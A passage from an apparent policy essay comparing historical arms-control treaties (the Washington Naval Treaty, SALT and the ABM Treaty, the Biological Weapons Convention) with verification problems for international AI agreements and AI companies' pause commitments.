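| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Capital ships kept at the start | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country had to tell the others when it authorised, started and finished a replacement, and how big the ship was. Nobody had a right to inspect, but a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide. A few hundred extra tons in a finished ship would have been much harder to spot.

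### Why Japan accepted less

The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's if Japan had 70%, and 1.67 times if Japan had 60%, which is the 5:3 ratio. American admirals wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's, because Japan would be fighting close to home. Naval professionals on both sides therefore thought 5:3 was unsafe.

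Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio because he expected Japan to fare worse in a building race. Naval construction was taking up to a third of Japan's national budget. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was objecting to. He also saw an advantage in a treaty that made the Americans reduce their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

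Kato was right about American industry but probably overestimated Congress's willingness to fund more warships. Two senators in Hughes's delegation, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, had told a colleague that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans. Hughes was therefore bargaining with ships that the United States could have built but probably would not have. This potential lead helped him only because Japan took it seriously.

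Japan also won a concession on bases. The three Pacific powers promised not to add fortifications or naval facilities on many of their islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Formosa (now Taiwan), or in Hong Kong. Hawaii, Singapore and the main Japanese islands were exempt. Without a well-equipped base nearby, the US Navy would have had trouble using its larger numbers in Japanese waters, so the two fleets were closer in strength there than in size. American military intelligence believed that Tokyo cared more about the bases than about the ratio. Hughes gave up little, since Congress wouldn't have paid for the bases anyway.

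The last dispute over the ratio concerned one battleship, the *Mutsu*. The Japanese said it was finished and wanted to keep it, while American experts said it was incomplete and should be scrapped. Japan kept it. To restore the ratio, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older ships in return.

### Reading the Japanese instructions

Throughout the conference, an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November it intercepted instructions that told Kato to avoid a clash with the Americans and the British. They also listed the terms he could accept, in order of preference:

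1. a ratio of 10:7;
2. a ratio of 10:6.5;
3. a ratio of 10:6, if Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their Pacific fortifications;
4. Hughes's original offer, which Kato was to avoid if possible.

A negotiator who has read such a list can wait for the other side to concede. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, calls this codebreaking the office's most celebrated achievement. He is a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) is more measured. Some translations arrived after newspapers had printed the same information, but others revealed arguments inside the Japanese government and helped the Americans persuade Japan to accept its minimum.

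Markle thinks the telegrams mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. On 27 November, the day before the crucial interception, Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original ratio. The ambassador had already reported, from his own conversations, that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would not support Kato if he took an extreme position.

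The final terms support Markle. Japan got the third item on its list, not the fourth, so the Americans did not quite hold it to its minimum. Even if Hughes would otherwise have conceded 10:6.5, Japan would have gained only 26,250 tons, less than one battleship of the largest permitted size. Reading the telegrams probably made it easier for Hughes to be stubborn, but it can't have changed the ratio by much. It may have done more harm later, because Yardley described the operation in a 1931 book, and Japanese opponents of the ratio could then say that the Americans had won it by reading Japan's telegrams.

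### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the treaty

The treaty limited total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. A country could have as many other warships as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Navies soon began building cruisers up to these limits.

Many people felt this was cheating. In December 1926 Thomas Butler, who chaired the naval committee of the House of Representatives, compared 25 American cruisers with 54 British and 27 Japanese ones. He complained that some powers had "brazenly violated the spirit" of the treaty, because everybody had understood the ratio to cover all warships, according to the Otago Daily Times' *The American Navy* (1926). The U.S. State Department contradicted him in a 1927 memorandum, which said that every nation had been free to build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

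In his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* (1927), Coolidge asked the other powers to limit the remaining classes of warship. A conference in Geneva that summer failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, closing a gap that had been obvious from the text of the 1922 treaty. It also postponed the building of replacement battleships until after 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

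Competition also moved to aircraft carriers. The treaty let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each by converting capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan both did so. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 had started as capital ships.

Japanese naval officers never stopped resenting the ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. The newspaper report *No Ratios* records that in November 1934 the Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, proposed a single upper limit for all navies. A month later Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty and called its continuation "inadmissible". Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that every nation was entitled to equal security but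 not to equal armament. His argument had merit, because Britain and the United States had other oceans to guard, so equal fleets would have made Japan supreme in the western Pacific. Japan could reply that the American definition of security left the United States with more ships.

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan's notice. Japan's buildup was slow enough for the United States to see it coming and start building its own battleships. Japan and Italy had also cheated by building some cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit, but the treaty ended because Japan openly withdrew. Its government no longer accepted an inferior place.

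### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the American government could not count Soviet missiles the way governments in 1922 could count one another's battleships. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American analysts had a fair idea of what Soviet factories could produce but not of what they were producing. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 2,000 by 1963. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open.

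Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. U-2 spy planes had found few signs of missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. He would not reveal the flights to prove his point.

The United States first recovered film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite in August 1960. That one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. After further flights, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers in September 1961 to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, and the United States was well ahead.

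By then Kennedy was president and had sped up two missile programmes, Minuteman on land and Polaris at sea. He didn't reverse course when the gap disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines. McNamara, still defense secretary, admitted that year that this was more than the country needed. He said that in 1961 officials had lacked reliable information about Soviet plans and had insured against a large Soviet build-up.

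The Soviet Union then built the missiles that Americans had imagined, going from about 200 ICBMs in 1964 to more than 1,400 by the end of the decade. This time American officials underestimated the buildup. In 1965 McNamara said the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete.

McNamara thought the Soviets were partly reacting to the American build-up, though it is hard to say how much. They had other reasons to want more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, and they kept building after the Americans stopped. But the mistaken American belief that the Soviets were ahead had certainly helped to create an American lead. By the time the two governments negotiated, the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers.

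### What the launcher freeze left out

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years.

| Launchers in service or under construction | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
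| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could add submarine launchers if it retired older ones, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

The Americans accepted a lower number of launchers because they were building no new ones, while the Soviets were adding many every year. A freeze therefore stopped a Soviet programme and required the United States to give up little in the short term. The United States also led in weapons that the agreement did not limit. It had about three times as many long-range bombers, as well as aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory and missiles with several warheads each. Its long-range forces carried about 5,700 warheads, and the Soviet Union's carried about 2,500.

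Senator Henry Jackson still objected, and he persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. Japanese admirals had objected to the 5:3 ratio on much the same grounds, although the United States, unlike Japan, was ahead in warheads. The public can easily understand a published ratio, while the advantages that balance it are often technical or secret. In 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for the next treaty. Equal ceilings were easier to defend at home, but ceilings this high required few cuts.

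### Why the two sides limited defences

The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. When McNamara and President Johnson raised the idea with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he objected that defence was moral and attack immoral.

McNamara's argument depended on who would strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and 100 interceptors that never miss. Against a full attack, the interceptors would stop only a tenth of the warheads. But if one side struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's warheads, its interceptors could stop the remaining 100. Interceptors would therefore help the attacker far more than the victim, giving both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Each side would also build more warheads, which were cheaper than interceptors, to get through the other's defence.

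The Soviet Union already had missile interceptors around Moscow. The United States had better technology, and in August 1969 a planned American system called Safeguard survived in the Senate by one vote. By then, Soviet leaders were keen to limit missile defences. Nixon insisted that they limit their missile launchers at the same time, so the American lead in defences, though the system had barely been built, helped to secure the launcher freeze.

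The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviets kept theirs at Moscow, while the Americans closed theirs in North Dakota in 1976, months after completing it.

Both agreements relied on satellites for verification. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's spy satellites, which the agreements referred to only as "national technical means", and not to hide its forces from them. Satellites could count silos, watch submarines under construction, and see the huge radars that a nationwide missile defence would need. Those radars took years to build, so seeing one under construction would give early warning of a breakout. The superpowers had argued for years about a few inspectors, but by 1972 satellites could check the most important limits without anyone entering the Soviet Union.

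This system caught at least one clear violation. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not permit one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation six years later, in 1989, and eventually took the radar down.

### How multiple warheads undid the freeze

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. After the main engines burn out, a small powered platform called a bus carries the warheads through space. The bus aims at the first target and releases a warhead, then adjusts its course and releases the next.

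The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. In June 1970 it began deploying the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, and in 1971 the Poseidon, a submarine missile that usually carried about ten. American planners wanted to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence and to cover more targets without paying for new silos. The ABM Treaty removed most of the need to overwhelm a defence, but production was already under way.

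MIRVs matter because they change the arithmetic of a first strike. In a simplified example, each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo, the two together have a 96% chance.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker uses | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
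| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 520 |
| 3 | 667 | 333 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 40 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can cover only half of the silos and uses up all its missiles doing so. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy nearly every silo and keep most of its own force. This requires no extra launchers on either side, so a freeze on launchers does not prevent it.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them about two years later. The American lead had lasted roughly five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the higher Soviet launcher numbers in the Interim Agreement mattered more than they had seemed to. The Soviets eventually had 308 of their largest missile, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each. These missiles could carry up to 3,080 warheads, more than the 2,108 needed to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos.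 The agreement's loose limits on silo size also allowed the Soviets to put a new six-warhead missile into silos built for a smaller one.

By the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which their missile silos would be open to attack. The fear was exaggerated, because submarines at sea would have survived with enough warheads to destroy the Soviet Union, but responding to it was still expensive. President Carter planned to move 200 new ten-warhead MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets could not tell where they were. President Reagan cancelled the shelters and put 50 of the missiles in ordinary silos.

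Henry Kissinger, who had managed SALT for Nixon, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had wanted to stop MIRV testing at the time and later considered the failure to do so a lost opportunity.

### Was a MIRV ban possible?

In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union proposed to ban making and deploying them, but not testing them, and refused the inspectors.

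Each offer suited the country that made it. The Americans had been testing for nearly two years, so a halt to tests would have left them with a weapon they knew how to build and the Soviets without one. The Soviet offer would have required the Americans to stop a programme weeks from deployment, while letting Soviet engineers keep testing until they caught up. The governments had a similar disagreement in 1946 about who should give up what first.

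Kissinger later argued that Moscow was not interested in a real ban on MIRVs, and there are good reasons to think he was right. Soviet leaders had spent a decade catching up with the United States and were unlikely to accept inferiority again in the most important new technology. American military leaders, whose support Nixon needed to get SALT through the Senate, wanted MIRVs because they had no other way to offset the growing number of Soviet launchers. A ban would have left the United States with fewer missiles than the Soviet Union and only one warhead on each.

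Verification was another obstacle. Satellite photos showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Even when the Soviets tested a missile with three warheads, American experts disagreed about what it could do. The Pentagon suspected it might work like a MIRV, while the CIA thought the warheads could not be aimed separately.

But verification was less of an obstacle than the American demand for inspectors suggests. A country can't rely on MIRVs without testing them in flight, and radars and listening posts outside the Soviet Union could observe those tests. A ban on flight tests could therefore have worked without inspectors, if it had begun before either side finished testing. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved, instead addressed verification by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if a country had tested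 that type with them.

Some in Washington also supported a ban. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to stop deploying MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon could have suspended American tests in 1969, as several senators wanted, and waited to see whether the Soviets would do the same. He could also have dropped the demand for inspectors. He did neither, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have responded to a better offer.

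The best time for a ban on testing was probably before the first American tests in August 1968, when it would have left both countries equally ignorant. The superpowers had planned to open SALT that autumn, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that month delayed the talks by more than a year. By 1970 a fair ban would have had to compensate either the side that was behind or the side giving up its lead. As in 1946, the leading country felt the least need to bargain when its lead was most valuable, and the present American lead in AI raises the same difficulty.

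### The American withdrawal in 2002

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

A country leaving the treaty had to state what extraordinary events had made it leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observes that governments may disagree about whether such a withdrawal is legitimate, and recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. When the United States withdrew, President Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that it was legal and said it did not threaten Russia. The United States later deployed a few dozen long-range interceptors, far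 too few to stop a Russian attack. Russian planners worried that it might build more, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal.

The withdrawal also ended the best chance of eliminating land-based MIRVs. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on American and Russian land-based missiles. The Russian parliament approved it only on condition that the ABM Treaty survived, and START II never came into force. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, but Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own.

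## The Biological Weapons Convention and Soviet cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. It provided no means of checking compliance, unlike the SALT limits on missiles signed a few weeks later, which relied on satellites for verification. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

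### Why Nixon gave up a working weapon

The American army began developing biological weapons in 1943. By the late 1960s it had a production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and stocks of several agents, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. Secret field trials had shown that such weapons could kill on a huge scale.

President Nixon's staff ordered a review of the US biological weapons programme in a memorandum dated 28 May 1969 (Meselson Archive, *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*). On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

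Biological weapons were of little use to the US military. Germs take days to make people ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological warfare, but the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up.

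Germ weapons were also cheap enough for countries that could never afford nuclear ones, and American research was showing those countries what was possible. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" as Nixon's most plausible motive. It gives less weight to the theory that he was reacting to a 1968 accident in which an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah, since that test used nerve gas. It also questions whether he was afraid of starting a global plague, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

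Nixon was therefore giving up a weapon that added little to American power but could have made weaker states much more powerful. Truman faced a much harder choice in 1946, when the atomic bomb was the main American advantage over the Soviet Union.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until March 1971, when it accepted a separate ban. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

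The convention forbids parties to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose because vaccine makers need dangerous germs too. Parties had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use.

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the council, a power that Baruch had tried to take away in 1946. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* calls the lack of a real verification mechanism a major flaw.

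American officials accepted the flaw because they doubted that inspections would work and had already decided to give up the weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent. States may be less willing to accept such a flaw in an AI agreement, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state that holds back alone could be left at a strategic disadvantage.

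### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, but Soviet biology had fallen behind. Stalin had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the field took decades to recover. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that new techniques for altering genes could produce better weapons.

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. It did make them, which gave it an innocent reason to buy equipment and hire biologists.

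At its height Biopreparat had around 40 sites and at least 30,000 employees. The whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories, may have employed about 60,000 people. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria that could resist antibiotics, while Vector, a centre in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run of less than a year. Alibek is an important witness, but other specialists dispute some of his claims, especially those about how far the work on new viruses had got.

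### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Alibek heard from a colleague that the true number was 105.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviets repeated the story about meat. The convention gave the Americans no right to visit the city. American scientists disagreed about what had happened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce germ weapons, considered the Soviet account plausible for years.

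Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to test it. The researchers interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at the army laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

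### Defectors and the admission of 1992

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector rather than from technical monitoring. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so they raised the matter with him privately instead of complaining to the Security Council.

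In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw production equipment far too large for the work their hosts described, and a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. The hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed (US State Department, 2025). Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted in May that the military had caused it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

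### Why Soviet leaders cheated

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's renunciation looked like a trick to them, because they could not imagine a great power giving up a weapon that worked. The United States kept a defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where it had once developed biological weapons, and the Soviets could have mistaken it for a secret weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence added to Soviet suspicion by using double agents to suggest that the weapons work was continuing.

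Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation and found old weapons buildings abandoned or in use for other things. His superiors still wanted the delegation to report evidence of an American programme.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that Soviet political leaders wanted to sign the convention for its propaganda value. He said the military opposed giving up any weapons but told the diplomats to go ahead, since without international controls nobody would know if it kept them.

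Both accounts may be true, because Shevchenko described the men who made the decision and Alibek described the scientists who carried it out. Ambition probably played a part as well, because Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet molecular biology and the army was the best source.

Inspections could have helped whichever motive mattered more. If Soviet leaders feared a secret American programme, their own inspectors could have seen Pine Bluff shut down. If they were taking advantage of a treaty that nobody could enforce, the risk of exposure might have deterred them. Nixon made a real concession, but few people in Moscow could confirm it, and some had reasons not to try.

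### One laboratory for medicine and weapons

A factory can use the same tanks and staff to grow bacteria for vaccines one month and for weapons the next. If bacteria divide every half hour and have enough food, one cell becomes about a billion in 15 hours, so a government can keep a few frozen vials instead of a stockpile. Workers can also sterilise a tank before an inspector arrives. Analysts could count missile silos from satellite images, but they could learn almost nothing about what was inside a fermenter.

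Defensive research adds to the problem, because scientists who want to protect people from a weapon have to study how it works. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the American government had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had also built a small germ plant in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could do so. The plant produced only harmless bacteria. American officials said the work was defensive, but they would have been very suspicious of the same work in Iran. The State Department says it has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted public health research from work that the convention forbids.

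UN inspections in Iraq suggest that verification is difficult but possible. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had far more power there than any ordinary treaty would give them. Iraqi officials told them that a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed. Trade records were more useful than laboratory visits, and showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals could need. In 1995, about four years after the war, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

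### The collapse of the protocol in 2001

The parties to the convention started negotiating a verification protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001. It would have required governments to declare certain facilities, such as defensive laboratories and those handling the most dangerous germs. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated any site where another party suspected a violation.

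On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would not help the United States catch cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. Drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits because competitors could learn a lot from seeing how a company grew a valuable organism. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the protocol has not been revived.

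Other countries besides the United States also obstructed the protocol. China, Iran and some others wanted it to loosen controls on the export of biological equipment, and Russia had tried to weaken it in other ways. Mahley's objection also had some merit, because a few random visits might well have missed a secret weapons team inside a real vaccine plant. But the draft would have forced a cheating government to file false declarations and prepare thousands of employees for visits, which would have given defectors and foreign intelligence services more lies to expose.

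### The contrast with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the verification system that the biological convention lacks. Each party had to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to these sites and to ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons ingredients. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile.

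| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical industry |
| Suspected violations | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Inspection at short notice, which no party has ever requested |
| Destruction of weapons | Each party's own word | Inspectors watched |

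Part of the difference is technical. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which are harder to hide than a few vials of a pathogen, and making it takes particular ingredients that inspectors can trace. Politics mattered too, because inspections would also affect civilian factories. American chemical companies helped to design inspections they could accept, while drug companies mostly resisted being inspected.

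Inspections have not stopped all cheating on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, declared an incomplete stockpile and used nerve gas again in 2017. In February 2026 European governments announced that epibatidine had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) describes epibatidine as a powerful nerve poison from dart frogs. Both conventions cover it because it is a toxin. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy group in Washington, wants the OPCW to inspect suspected Russian sites and, if Russia refuses, suspend its voting rights. The biological convention gives its parties no comparable procedure.

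### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

*Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that the United States first said explicitly in April 2021 that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme. The State Department's 2025 report repeats the charge and says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. The public evidence is mostly indirect. Russia is renovating an institute at Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, and its yearly reports to the other parties say it has "nothing new to declare". New laboratories would also suit defensive research, so outsiders have to take much of the American case on trust.

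The report also accuses North Korea of having an offensive programme. It says Chinese military research on toxins raises concerns, and that the United States can't tell whether China destroyed the weapons programme it is thought to have had until at least the late 1980s.

Russia in turn accuses the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The United States has openly paid for decades to secure dangerous germs in former Soviet laboratories. In 2022 Russia lodged the only complaint ever made under Article VI of the convention. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

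On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of US national intelligence, released documents about American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. The State Department had publicly described the work in Ukraine in 2020, according to Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*. The Irish fact-checker Raymond (2026) treats her claims as misinformation in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. A week after the release, the Russian general in charge of defence against biological weapons said the documents proved that Ukraine had broken the convention (Lenta.ru, *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии*, 2026).

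Russia has accused Germany as well. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* calls it suspicious that Germany failed to submit its yearly report in 2026, for the first time in 40 years. A missing report is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, but there are no inspectors who could clear Germany.

Washington and Moscow both now say they want verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. A year later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with effective checks, according to *Лаврову померещился "бионапад" на РФ*, a Ukrainian report in Focus. The report notes that he offered no evidence for his latest accusations. In 2022 the convention's parties set up a working group whose topics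 include compliance and verification. Its ninth session was due in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events.

### Whether the ban was worthless

The convention did very little to restrain a determined rival. It bound the United States, which had already given up germ weapons, and left the Soviet Union as the only superpower with them for almost two decades. South Africa, also a party, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Finke points out that none of the 189 parties has ever used the right to withdraw, but a government that can cheat in secret has no need to. Japan, by contrast, had to leave the naval treaty openly because it could not hide a fleet of battleships.

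Most countries with a modern drug industry could make germ weapons, but the State Department accuses only two of having an offensive programme today. No government claims a right to such weapons. Even the Russian International Affairs Council, which considers the convention badly out of date, credits it with creating a powerful stigma. The Soviet government evidently felt that stigma, since it worked hard to hide Biopreparat. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because they couldn't deter enemies who didn't know about them.

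The convention is only part of the reason for this restraint. Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s, long before there was a treaty, and the drawbacks that put off American generals would have put off others too. The ban probably did most to discourage governments that were only mildly tempted, because to them an unreliable weapon wasn't worth a bad reputation.

The United States did not resume making germ weapons after Sverdlovsk or after Yeltsin's admission. In the terms of the formal models, restraint was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did, but because the weapons were of little use, not because racing was too dangerous. If American generals had believed that germs could decide a war, a treaty without inspectors would probably not have survived the news from Sverdlovsk.

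## AI companies' promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

AI companies have promised since 2018 to hold back under certain conditions. Like the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, they appointed no inspectors, and later versions of the promises gave them more ways to avoid keeping them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, usually for days or weeks. Each company decided on its own when to stop and start again.

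### The promises and their conditions

OpenAI made the most generous promise, in its 2018 charter. It feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stages of building AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

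The clause addressed a danger that appears in several formal models, in which a developer that is behind is still close enough to win by cutting corners. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were value-aligned and how close they were, so no rival could count on its help. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause and a cap on investors' returns as two ways to give the company an incentive to behave well.

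In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the clause out, according to Euronews (2026). The same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Sharing might stop one company from dominating everyone else, but it would not prevent loss of control and could make it more likely by adding competitors.

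Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was going to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. The company hoped this would give its engineers a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because an unsolved problem would delay the next model. But Anthropic also defined the levels, tested the models and could amend the policy.

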